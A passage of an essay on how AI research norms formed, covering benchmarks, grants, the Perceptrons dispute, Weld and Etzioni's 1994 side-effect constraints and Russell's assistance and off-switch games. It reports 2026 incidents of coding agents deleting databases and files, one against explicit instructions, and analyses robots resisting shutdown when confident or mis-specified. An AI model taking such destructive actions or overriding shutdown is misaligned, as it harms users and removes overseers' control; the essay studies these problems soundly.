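Both studies measure what researchers wrote, so neither can show that researchers' values determined what anyone built. Birhane and colleagues also found that the share of papers with an author from a company rose from 24% to 55% in ten years, which fits the rival view that funding shapes researchers' norms. Companies now influence benchmarks as well. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) argues that the benchmarks AI companies highlight serve market positioning more than measurement. Many of these benchmarks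 supposedly test general knowledge or reasoning but mostly cover science and mathematics.

### How far grants can redirect research

A funder who wants more safety research could pay for it. The best measurements of how well this works come from medicine, where the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) sometimes sets aside $2–3 million for a narrow topic such as brain tumours in children. *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers, 2019) compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated budget limits. The winners published more and their work moved towards the topic, but both effects faded within four to five years.

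Myers also used data on which scientists applied for which grant competitions to estimate how much money it takes to change the direction of their research. Scientists would need to expect about $4 million to shift their work by 30%, a change that is common in the data. None of the usual NIH grants provides that much. Scientists are far more willing to apply when the topic is close to what they already do. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity has roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) finds that targeted grants seem to attract more productive scientists, which may more than cover the extra cost.

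These results are consistent with DARPA's success, because DARPA didn't have to persuade many researchers to change direction. It acted when other money was scarce, and its contests brought in researchers from companies and from statistics who already used the winning methods. Conferences and other sponsors also adopted the test, so it outlasted any single grant. This suggests that a safety funder would do better to support newcomers and people in neighbouring fields, or to establish a test that others keep using, than to pay established researchers to switch.

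Companies do build on public research, at least in medicine. The NIH ranks applications and funds them in order until its budget runs out, and those just above and just below the cutoff are about equally good. Some research areas happened to have more of their borderline applications above the cutoff, so they received extra money more or less by luck. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) used this variation to estimate that each additional $10 million led to 2.7 more patents by private companies, after allowing for any private research that the public money displaced.

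However, half of those patents were for diseases other than the one the grant targeted. Funders can evidently bring about inventions without controlling their purpose, so someone who pays for safety research might find that companies use the results mainly to make models more capable. The comparison with AI is loose, because drug companies depend heavily on published biology while leading AI companies do much of their own research. Also, a patented invention may never become a product.

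### The case for computing power

In the 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that general methods that can use more computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. In Sutton's examples, which included chess, Go and speech recognition, researchers spent years building expert knowledge into their programs, and simpler programs on faster machines then outperformed them. On this view, benchmarks only recorded which methods performed best.

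AlexNet's history supports Sutton. Koch and Peterson point out that its design was nearly identical to LeNet's, a neural network from 1989. The difference was scale. LeNet had three hidden layers and about 10,000 adjustable numbers, while AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million, and graphics chips made it practical to train. Google had founded its neural-network laboratory, Google Brain, in 2011, a year before AlexNet won, so at least one rich company with the data and a commercial use for the results was already investing.

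Sara Hooker's idea of the hardware lottery complicates this account. As Gururaja and colleagues summarise it, an idea succeeds partly because it suits the hardware of its time. Chipmakers developed GPUs for video games and film effects, and the chips turned out to be good at the arithmetic that neural networks need. With different chips, another method might have scaled better. This weakens the claim that the best idea won, but it doesn't suggest that research norms mattered more, since gamers paid for the chips. Chance mattered less after 2012, when companies began designing chips for neural networks. Other methods now have to compete on hardware built for neural networks, much as other reactors had to compete with light-water designs that the US Navy had already paid for.

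Computing power probably explains most of why neural networks won, but not what people trained them to do. More computing makes a model better at whatever its makers measure, and ImageNet's makers measured accuracy on labelled pictures. They could have run the same contest on the same chips and also deducted points for confident mistakes. Computing power also didn't determine how quickly people noticed that neural networks worked. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson says that without benchmarks such as ImageNet, the field might have taken many more years to accept neural networks, because they carried so much stigma.

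### The Perceptrons controversy

Much of that stigma went back to the 1969 book *Perceptrons*. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had built the perceptron, an early neural network that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total is above a threshold. He promoted it eagerly, and *Science* covered it under the headline "Human Brains Replaced?". Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI at MIT, disliked the publicity and the lack of mathematical rigour. In the book, he and Seymour Papert dismissed most writing on the subject as scientifically worthless and proved that a simple perceptron can't solve certain easy problems.

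The standard example of a task no perceptron can do is to answer "yes" when exactly one of two switches is on and "no" otherwise. A perceptron adds the weights of the switches that are on, *a* and *b*, and answers "yes" if the total is greater than a threshold *t*. With both switches off, the total is 0 and the answer must be "no", so *t* is at least 0. With one switch on, the answer must be "yes", so *a* and *b* are each greater than *t*. Then *a* + *b* is greater than 2*t*, which is at least *t*, so the perceptron wrongly answers "yes" when both switches are on.

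A network with an extra layer can detect when exactly one of two switches is on. One unit detects that at least one switch is on, another detects that both are, and a third activates when the first is active and the second isn't. But such networks were hard to train. Koch and Peterson describe neural networks as dead for decades after the book, until David Rumelhart and others revived them in the 1980s with backpropagation, a procedure that works backwards from an error to adjust every connection. By the early 2000s neural networks had fallen out of favour again. They were slow and awkward to train, and some researchers interviewed by Gururaja and colleagues also blamed funders for neglecting ideas that didn't score well immediately. If they are right, benchmarks held neural networks back before making them dominant in 2012.

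Hostility clearly delayed the field, but probably by much less than the 43 years between *Perceptrons* and AlexNet. If computing power doubled every two years, researchers in 2012 had about three million times as much as those in 1969. A training run that took a week in 2012 would have taken more than 50,000 years in 1969. Researchers in 1969 also had no ImageNet. With a kinder reception, they might have found backpropagation sooner and used small networks for more tasks, but they couldn't have built a large one.

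This looks like a delay rather than a change of direction, because researchers returned to the same basic idea once it produced results. If a field rejected a powerful method on safety grounds, researchers would probably return to that method too, although the delay could be valuable if people used the time to find a safer substitute.

While neural networks were out of favour in the 1990s, many researchers turned to support vector machines, which scored well and came with mathematical guarantees about their errors. At NeurIPS in 2017, Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht accepted an award for a paper from ten years earlier and recalled how the conference's "rigor police" had kept them honest about such guarantees. They compared the new work on neural networks to alchemy. Yann LeCun, who had designed LeNet, replied angrily that avoiding methods that work better because nobody can yet explain them is like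 looking for lost keys under a street light when you dropped them somewhere else. Most of the field had already taken LeCun's side, dropping its standard of rigour once the methods that met it could no longer match the best scores.

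## The 1994 proposal to make software agents safe before release

Weld and Etzioni (1994), two computer scientists at the University of Washington, asked AI researchers to make safety a condition of releasing their programs. Their paper, *The First Law of Robotics*, subtitled "a call to arms", takes its title from Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. They presented it at AAAI, a major conference for the whole field, eighteen years before AlexNet. The paper included a method for stopping a program from doing damage while carrying out an order. Few researchers took up the method, and AI soon moved away from the kind of program it was designed for. By 2026, AI agents were destroying people's files in much the way the paper had described.

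### An agent that chose its own methods

Weld and Etzioni had a practical reason to worry, because they were building such an agent. *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes a "softbot", or software robot, that used Unix commands and early internet services to carry out requests such as sending budget memos to someone called Mitchell at Carnegie Mellon. The user stated a goal and the softbot worked out the steps. Weld and Etzioni saw this ability to choose its own steps as the greatest danger, because many plans can achieve the same goal. For example, a softbot told to bring disk use below 90% might delete irreplaceable documents.

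The softbot relied on classical planning. A classical planner represents the world as a list of facts, and each action as the facts it requires and the facts it changes. It then searches for a sequence of actions that makes the goal true.

Weld and Etzioni considered giving the agent a score for every possible state of the world, so that it could weigh harm against benefit. But the agent would then have to look for the best plan instead of any acceptable one, which in the worst case would mean comparing every plan. Proving in a richer logic that each action was harmless would also take too long. They settled for simple constraints that an existing planner could check as it built a plan.

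### Two kinds of constraint

A *dont-disturb* constraint specifies a condition that the agent must never make false, even to achieve the user's goal. If the agent can free disk space only by deleting valuable files, it should refuse. A *restore* constraint is weaker, so the agent may break the condition while it works but should repair it before finishing. For example, it might decompress old mail to search it, then compress it again. If the user's goal conflicts with a restore constraint, the goal takes priority.

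Let *W*₀ be the state of the world when the agent receives its order, and *W*ⱼ the state after its *j*th action. A plan of *n* actions satisfies dont-disturb(*C*) if everything *C* is true of in *W*₀ still satisfies *C* in every state from *W*₁ to *W*ₙ. It satisfies restore(*C*) if the same holds in the final state, *W*ₙ, except where the goal itself requires *C* to be false.

The definition therefore forbids only new violations. If a constraint requires a user's files to be private and one of them is already public, the agent may leave it public. This also prevents contradictions between rules. If one person wants a file to be public and another wants it to be private, no agent can satisfy both, but as dont-disturb constraints the two rules only forbid the agent to change the file's current status. An agent that does nothing satisfies every dont-disturb constraint, so any set of them can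 be obeyed. No general procedure can determine whether a set of ordinary constraints is consistent.

### Deleting a file safely

In Weld and Etzioni's main example, the agent has to free disk space and considers deleting a file called paper.tex, which nobody has copied to the backup tape. The user has given it this constraint, where ∨ means "or":

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(*f*) ∨ isa(*f*, file))

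In other words, any file that exists now must stay on the disk or be on tape. Deleting paper.tex would make the second half false, so the constraint would then depend entirely on the first half. Before adding the deletion to its plan, the planner works this out and flags a danger unless the file is on tape. It then has four possible responses:

- **Disavow** means accepting the action because its effect was already true at the start. That would work if paper.tex were already gone, but it is still on the disk.
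- **Confront** means preventing an effect that occurs only under certain conditions. For example, moving a file may overwrite another only if both have the same name, so an agent could rename one first. Deletion has no such condition to remove.
- **Evade** means letting the effect happen but making sure that the constraint still holds afterwards. Here, the planner can add a step that copies paper.tex to tape.
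- **Refuse** means dropping the action and looking for another way to reach the goal.

Evasion succeeds because the constraint holds after every step of the new plan:

| Moment | On disk | On tape | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Yes | No | Holds |
| After archiving | Yes | Yes | Holds |
| After archiving and deleting | No | Yes | Holds |
| After deleting without archiving | No | No | Broken |

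If the machine had no tape drive, the planner would have to reject this deletion and try something else, such as deleting a file that was already on tape. If nothing else worked, the disk would stay full.

### What the method cost and assumed

The check takes little computation. Its running time is proportional to *e* × *c*, where *e* is the number of effects the action has and *c* is the number of terms in the constraint. An action with five effects and a constraint with 40 terms would need about 200 comparisons. The time needed for the whole search is harder to predict. Rejecting an action leaves fewer plans to explore, but the planner may have to search much deeper for a safe one, or may never stop.

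Restore constraints were less reliable. The planner first found a way to achieve the goal and only then tried to clean up, so it could choose a messy method when a tidy one was available. Weld and Etzioni hadn't run into this problem in practice, because most actions on a computer or in a kitchen are easy to reverse.

The method's assumptions were much harder to meet than its computing requirements. The agent had to know everything relevant about the starting state, and nothing else could change the world while it worked. Every action had to have completely predictable effects, and a programmer had to list them all. The softbot itself didn't meet these conditions. Its builders described its knowledge of people on the internet as "radically incomplete" and acknowledged that they hadn't yet implemented the safety ideas.

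Weld and Etzioni presented the constraints as an illustration rather than the right definition of harm, and ended with a list of open questions. The most important was how to drop the assumptions of complete information and a static world. They also left Asimov's phrase about inaction mostly unresolved. An agent that tried to stop people from harming themselves would need to understand their goals, and Weld and Etzioni suspected that users would find it extremely annoying.

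### Who answered the call

A few researchers responded directly to Weld and Etzioni's paper. Pynadath and Tambe gave their 2002 paper, *Revisiting Asimov's First Law*, the subtitle "A Response to the Call to Arms". A 2009 book on safety in multi-agent systems reprinted Weld and Etzioni's paper. In a comment on SeekingEternity's LessWrong post *Etzioni: AI will empower us, not exterminate us* (2014), Luke Muehlhauser called the paper one of the most-read mainstream papers on long-term AI safety, but noted that it wasn't about superintelligence.

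The 1994 proposal doesn't seem to have led to a research programme. At the same conference 28 years later, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* that incomplete goals appeared to be "an overlooked topic" in classical planning, and they didn't cite the 1994 paper. They suggest that planning researchers ignored side effects because they usually describe a world by hand for one task and leave out whatever that task doesn't need. For example, if the description doesn't include a vase, the planner can't detect that it has broken one.

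Planning researchers kept working on strict prohibitions. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz and colleagues, 2022) tests ways to find plans during which a dangerous condition never becomes true. But planning had lost its central place in AI, probably in large part because people had to write out the facts and actions for every new domain. Weld and Etzioni's group moved on to more specialised agents, including a 1997 shopping program that relied partly on learning from examples. After 2012, most of the field turned to neural networks.

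Robohub lists three rules that Etzioni later suggested for AI: it should be subject to the laws that apply to its human operator, disclose that it isn't human, and keep information confidential unless its source approves. A court or regulator could enforce these rules, whereas the 1994 constraints were conditions for a planner to check.

### The problem returns as "negative side effects"

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley describe the same problem for agents that learn from rewards. They imagine a robot that earns a reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase is in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because nothing in its reward depends on the vase. They call such damage a negative side effect. They don't use the 1994 method when discussing it, and mention that method in one sentence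 near the end of the paper, among earlier calls for safety research.

They had good reason to look for another approach, because a designer can penalise a robot for breaking a vase but can't list everything else it might damage. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes a case few designers would have written a constraint for, in which a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and smeared them around the house as it continued cleaning.

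Amodei and colleagues therefore suggested penalising change in general. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) discusses a version in which the agent's total reward is its task reward minus λ*d*, where *d* measures how far the world has moved from some baseline and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose that breaking the vase counts as one unit of change and spares the robot a detour that would lose it one point. With λ at 0.5 the robot breaks the vase, and with λ at 2 it goes round. But if the detour would lose it three points, the robot would break the vase even with λ at 2, which a dont-disturb constraint would never allow.

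The choice of baseline is another problem. A dont-disturb constraint compares the world with its starting state, which is reasonable if only the agent can change anything. In a house full of people, a robot penalised for every change would try to stop them from moving things. Comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing avoids this, but a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box may drop it. Amodei and colleagues also suggested making the agent uncertain about its reward, which is close to Stuart Russell's approach.

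Even with a good baseline, a plan that changes less may not do less harm. Klassen and colleagues simulated a truck that leaks oil on its way to a factory, blocking the paths of a beaver and a raccoon. An ordinary plan caused 17 side effects and blocked all three of the animals' possible goals. A plan that minimised changes caused 13 side effects but still blocked all three goals. A plan designed to keep those goals achievable blocked only one, though it took 38 seconds to compute instead of half a second.

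*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) prompted much more work than Weld and Etzioni's 1994 paper. It proposed experiments, and a year later *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) supplied a simple test based on the puzzle game Sokoban, in which an agent can push a box into a position from which it can't be retrieved. DARPA's speech contests had shown how a shared test could attract researchers, and Weld and Etzioni hadn't offered one. But the 2016 paper also came from researchers in what had become the dominant branch of AI, so the test may not explain the difference.

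### A deleted database in 2026

On 26 February 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost a database holding two and a half years of students' homework, projects and scores. Grigorev (2026) explains in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* that he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a website to Amazon's cloud with Terraform. Terraform keeps a record of the servers and databases it manages, and its "destroy" command deletes everything the record lists.

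Grigorev had left the record on an old computer, so Terraform treated the existing system as missing and began to create a second one. He stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates, then copied the old record across so that the agent could compare the two. He didn't notice when the agent replaced the current record with the old one, which listed the real system. The agent then ran "destroy", explaining that this would be "cleaner and simpler" than deleting the duplicates individually. The command deleted the database and its automatic backups. Amazon's staff found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it a day later.

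A 1994 planner might have made the same mistake. Suppose its constraint required every database to exist or have a backup. If its list of facts wrongly described the record as containing only duplicates, it would have found no threat to the real database. Even if the list had correctly shown the database on the record, the planner might have approved the deletion because backups existed, unless a programmer had specified that "destroy" removed those too, which Grigorev himself hadn't expected. With accurate information, the planner would have copied the data elsewhere or refused the deletion.

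Wrong information caused other losses that year. Cross (2026) reports in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* that in September an agent told to change only a test copy deleted about 48,000 real files. It did so because it misread a Windows link from one folder to another. In November, the law professor William Baude asked an agent to renumber some pages and lost a syllabus and a year of lecture notes. He recovered them from Dropbox's version history, which the agent couldn't reach.

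In another case, an agent acted against its instructions. In April, the agent, which was running on an Anthropic model, deleted the database and backups of the software company PocketOS with a single command, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the agent later produced a statement that it had broken its rules by guessing instead of checking. A written instruction to a language model only makes some outputs less likely, whereas a constraint in a classical planner is a test that each action must pass before it enters the plan.

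### Whether wider adoption would have helped

Wider adoption of the proposal in 1994 would probably have done little to make the language models behind today's agents safer. The proposed check examines a complete list of actions and their effects, which a language model doesn't have. Researchers still study classical planning, but those who had spent two decades improving the check would have had to start again when the field changed methods. They might have recognised the general problem of side effects sooner, but until recently few agents had enough access to do much damage.

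The idea could still have influenced the software around the models. An agent's commands pass through ordinary programs, which can require a backup before a deletion or block the deletion. But it is again hard to know what a command will do, since it can start another program with effects that nobody has listed. Limiting what the agent can reach is often easier. Willison quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, who found that GPT-5.6 most commonly deleted files unexpectedly when users had given it full access, without a sandbox (a restricted area for running programs) or automatic review.

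Engineers could think of such protections without the 1994 paper. Weld and Etzioni mentioned that a Macintosh would refuse to erase its startup disk. After losing the database, Grigorev turned on deletion protection, kept backups outside Terraform's control and stopped letting agents run Terraform commands. The last measure resembles Kletz's approach to chemical plants more than Weld and Etzioni's, because it removes the dangerous ability instead of relying on the agent to use it carefully.

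Weld and Etzioni also expected public rejection to give developers a strong reason to make agents safe. So far, people have adopted agents despite these failures. PocketOS founder Jer Crane complained after the company's loss that the industry was connecting agents to working systems faster than it was building safeguards for them.

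## Stuart Russell's proposal to change what AI research aims at

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wants to change the goal of AI research itself, whereas Weld and Etzioni wanted researchers to make agents safe before releasing them. He argues that researchers should stop building machines that pursue fixed objectives, and should count a machine as good AI only if it benefits people. Russell has campaigned for this since 2015, and his group has worked out how a machine might behave if it didn't know exactly what people wanted. Under some conditions, such a machine would let people switch it off. In 2025 the approach produced a helpful assistant in the video game Minecraft, but the companies that train the most capable models don't appear to train them this way.

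### The standard model

In the 2020 slides *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*, Russell uses "standard model" to mean building machines that optimise an objective supplied from outside. Control theory, statistics and economics rest on the same assumption. Russell objects that people can't specify their objectives completely and correctly. King Midas, for example, starved because his wish for everything he touched to turn to gold also applied to his food.

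A robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for how much dirt it picks up, for example, would earn the most reward by dumping the dirt out and picking it up again. A designer could reward a clean floor instead, but that may be wrong in some other way. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, point out that nobody can prove a specification correct, because "beneficial" has no formal definition to check it against.

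Russell told Alex Woodson of the Carnegie Council in 2020 that researchers had got away with the standard model because their machines were mostly stupid and confined to the lab. A chess program, for example, does not try to bribe the referee. A more capable machine could find more ways to satisfy the literal objective, so better AI may produce worse results under the standard model.

Russell traces the mistake to how researchers define intelligence. People count as intelligent if their actions tend to achieve their goals, and researchers applied the same definition to machines. Russell would instead call a machine beneficial if its actions tend to achieve *our* goals. If the field adopted this standard, a machine that skillfully pursued the wrong goal would count as bad AI, whereas researchers now might call it good AI with a safety problem.

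In his 2017 slides, *Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell asked "Can we change the way AI defines itself?" and observed that civil engineers say they design bridges, without adding that the bridges will stay up. He put it more bluntly in a 2019 version of the slides: "It isn't 'AI safety,' it's AI". In the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell (2024) called "making AI safe" a conceptual trap, because it treats AI systems as if they had arrived on an alien spaceship and safety researchers had to make them harmless.

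### From an open letter to a textbook

The campaign began in January 2015, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking for more research on making AI "robust and beneficial". CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) puts the number of scientists and safety researchers among the first signatories at over 70, and the total number of signatories later passed 8,000. The Future of Life Institute's own page for the letter (2015) lists all three founders of DeepMind, Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Ilya Sutskever, Weld and Etzioni.

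The letter described most earlier AI research as "neutral with respect to purpose". The longer paper by Russell and colleagues gave examples of the research the letter called for, and quoted Weld and Etzioni's warning that society would reject unsafe agents. It separated four problems: proving that a system meets its formal requirements, making sure those requirements have no unwanted consequences, keeping outsiders from manipulating the system, and letting people correct it once it is running.

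Signing was easy, because the letter asked for this work alongside research on capability and didn't ask anyone to give up the standard model. Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, reported that within days of the letter Elon Musk promised $10 million in research grants. That may not have redirected many established researchers, if it takes as much money to get computer scientists to change topics as it does for the medical scientists Myers studied.

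Russell co-founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which was supporting research by 2016. Its purpose, according to the 2017 slides, was to "reorient the general thrust of AI research towards provably beneficial systems". Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* made the case for this change to general readers.

Russell could also reach students through *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook since 1995, which he wrote with Peter Norvig of Google. In the first three editions, the designer gives the machine an objective. The fourth edition, from 2020, drops the assumption that this objective is fixed and known, according to its publisher, Pearson. The machine may now be uncertain about what the people it works for want.

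This is good evidence that Russell changed at least one statement of the field's norms. But his 2020 slides list rebuilding search, planning and reinforcement learning as work still to be done, so a student who accepted the new definition in the book's opening would still have learned mostly how to optimise a given objective.

### Assistance games

Russell proposes three principles for a better machine. Its only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain about what they are, and it learns about them from human behaviour. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, expressed these principles as a game between a human and a robot on the same side. Researchers now call it an assistance game, and it has six parts:

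- a set of possible states of the world, *s*, and a set of actions for each player, *a*ᴴ for the human and *a*ᴿ for the robot
- a rule giving the probability of each next state after both players act
- a parameter, θ, which describes what the human wants and which only the human knows
- a reward, *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ), which both players receive
- a probability distribution over the first state and θ, which both players know
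- a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, which can make later rewards count for less

Both players try to maximise the expected value of *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …, where *r*₀ is the reward in the first round, *r*₁ the reward in the second and so on. The robot receives the same reward as the human, but it has to work out from the human's behaviour what produces it. It doesn't adopt the human's desires as its own, so after watching someone make coffee every morning, it should learn to bring them coffee, not to want coffee itself.

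The shared reward also gives the human a reason to teach the robot. In an example from the 2019 slides, a person values a paperclip at 49 cents and a staple at 51 cents. She makes two items, and then the robot, which doesn't know her preferences, makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

| She makes | Value | Robot then makes | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | $1.02 | 90 staples | $45.90 | $46.92 |
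| One of each | $1.00 | 50 of each | $50.00 | $51.00 |

If she were alone, she would make two staples. But the robot would infer from this that she much prefers staples. By making one of each, she gives up two cents and gains about four dollars. Earlier methods for learning from human behaviour assumed that people act as if no robot were watching, so they could not account for this kind of teaching.

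### The off-switch game

A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to resist being switched off. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether making the machine uncertain about its objective would remove that reason. In the paper's model, a robot can act at once without human oversight, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while a human decides whether to stop it.

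Suppose the robot believes that its action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Its three options then have these expected values:

- **Acting at once** yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- **Switching itself off** yields 0.
- **Waiting for a human who never errs** yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human stops the action whenever it would do harm.

Waiting is the robot's best choice, though nobody has programmed it to value its off switch, because the human knows something the robot doesn't and the robot benefits from letting her use that knowledge. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that when the human is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

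Real people make mistakes. If the human misjudges the action with probability *e*, a good action goes ahead with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*. The expected value of waiting is then 6(1 − *e*) − 4*e*, or 6 − 10*e*.

| Human's error rate | Value of waiting | Value of acting | Robot's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 2 | Wait |
| 0.2 | 4 | 2 | Wait |
| 0.4 | 2 | 2 | Either |
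| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | Act |

The robot should therefore wait only if the human errs less than 40% of the time. This limit depends on the robot's confidence. If the robot thinks the action is good with probability *p*, acting yields 10(2*p* − 1) and waiting yields 10(*p* − *e*), so waiting beats acting only when *e* is less than 1 − *p*. The robot defers only if it thinks the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that was 99% sure would override anyone who erred more than 1% of the time.

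Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot's deference to people has limits, and they think some limits are desirable. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, shouldn't let the child switch it off. The worry is that a much more capable machine might treat adults the same way. In the researchers' model, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, which makes deference more attractive, but a robot that is confident enough still stops deferring.

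Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot permanently uncertain about the objective, because it would then be bad at choosing useful actions. The loss grows as the robot gets more options. The game also assumes that the robot can learn about the objective only from the human's decision. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an agent of this kind will shut down when asked, but only under certain conditions, including that the human never asks unnecessarily and that the agent knows what the human has observed.

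### Wrong beliefs about what people want

The off-switch result also depends on the robot starting with sensible beliefs. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) showed what could happen if a programmer made a mistake. In one of its examples, a safe action is worth 1, and a risky action is really worth 2 − 52θ. θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. But one robot in ten is programmed with a plus sign instead of the minus, and believes that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54.

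The faulty robot always takes the risky action, because both 2 and 54 are better than 1. In 5% of games the robot is faulty and θ is 1, so the human loses 50. That is an average loss of 2.5 per game, more than the human can win even when everything goes well. An off switch doesn't help, because the robot is uncertain about θ but treats its faulty formula as correct, so it expects to do better by ignoring the order to stop.

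Carey then considered a robot with a hard-coded rule to obey shutdown orders whatever it believes. With this rule, the human could get an average of 0.9 per game. The rule still fails if the faulty robot can avoid the situations in which the switch works. Carey concluded that a robot's obedience should depend on one small part that engineers can check thoroughly, rather than on all its beliefs being correct. If Carey is right, even a machine designed from the start to want correction needs a separate safeguard.

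Russell's group had already examined part of this problem. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) write that a robot's model of human preferences will almost certainly be wrong. They found that a robot disobeys too often if its model leaves out something people care about. For example, a cleaning robot with no concept of noise might keep vacuuming at midnight after being told to stop, because its model includes no reason to stop. A robot whose model includes irrelevant factors obeys more.

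They therefore suggest giving robots richer models than seem necessary, and a way of estimating preferences that nearly always leads them to obey a person's first order. If such a robot's estimates favour disobeying that first order, its model is probably missing something and it should defer. This is a useful but partial reply to the objection. Carey answers that a robot able to detect some kinds of error will still resist correction for the others. Carey's argument seems stronger, since people most need an off switch when the designers have made a mistake that nobody foresaw.

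### People who err and people who disagree

Milli and colleagues also argue that when people are not perfectly rational, a robot that works out what they want can serve them better than one that follows every order, but only if it sometimes refuses. For example, a self-driving car should give way to an owner who takes over because it is going too fast in snow, but not to a child who switches on manual driving by accident. They want machines eventually to judge when to obey and to err towards obedience until then, which won't satisfy anyone who wants an off switch that always works.

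The definition of an assistance game also doesn't specify how a robot should interpret what people do, which may be the hardest part. Someone who keeps putting off a report may not care about it or may care a great deal but be weak-willed, and the behaviour looks the same either way. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) suggests using models of human thinking from cognitive science. These should help with familiar mistakes, but no current model covers everything people do. Russell's 2017 slides describe humans as "nasty, irrational, inconsistent, weak-willed", and present this as a reason for working hard.

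A machine that serves many people must also weigh their preferences against each other. The 2019 slides begin with the economist John Harsanyi's theorem that, if everyone agrees about how likely future events are, any policy that can't be improved for one person without harming another maximises a weighted sum of their preferences. The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Russell and two colleagues showed in 2018 that when people disagree about the future, more weight should go to those whose predictions come true. Each person could accept this in advance, since each expects to be right.

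Other difficulties are older than AI. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" who gets so much more satisfaction from everything than other people do that maximizing total satisfaction would mean giving it everything. Some people enjoy the suffering of others, and Russell would have the machine ignore such preferences. A machine that served only its owner would avoid these problems, but it might help the owner harm everyone else. Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026) reports that Russell wants a machine to put humanity's interests ahead of its user's when the machine lacks information.

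### An assistant that builds houses

For years nobody could solve assistance games on a realistic scale. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that these games are far easier to solve than cooperative games in general, because the only hidden information is θ, the human's goal. But a solution still has to cover every combination of a state and a possible goal, so 1,000 states and 1,000 goals make a million combinations. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) still described solving such a game as having "thus far been intractable". Most experiments used around ten possible goals, such as collecting lemons or gemstones.

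Russell's group went much further in *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), training an assistant to help people build houses in a version of Minecraft, a game in which players place and break blocks. Only the human sees a blueprint of the house. The building area measures 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The human and the assistant both gain a point for each correct placement or removal and lose a point for each wrong one.

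The team first tried PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. The assistant learned to do almost nothing, because its early guesses were usually wrong and lost points. The team then developed AssistanceZero, a method that separates guessing from acting. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the human will do next. During training, a search procedure uses these predictions to try out sequences of actions before choosing one. The assistant practised with a simulated human, which the team built from recordings of five people in 18 building sessions.

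They compared it with two assistants trained by imitation. One learned to predict what a human builder would do next, much as a coding tool completes a programmer's line. The other had the same training and then learned to copy an expert helper, which resembles an early stage of training a chatbot. All three worked with the simulated human on houses they hadn't seen before.

| Assistant | House completed | Actions by the human | Share built by the assistant |
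|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Copies an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Assistance game | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the assistant that copied an expert and 4.0 for an actual expert. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, if it had built a wall too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it could work out the right height and remove the others.

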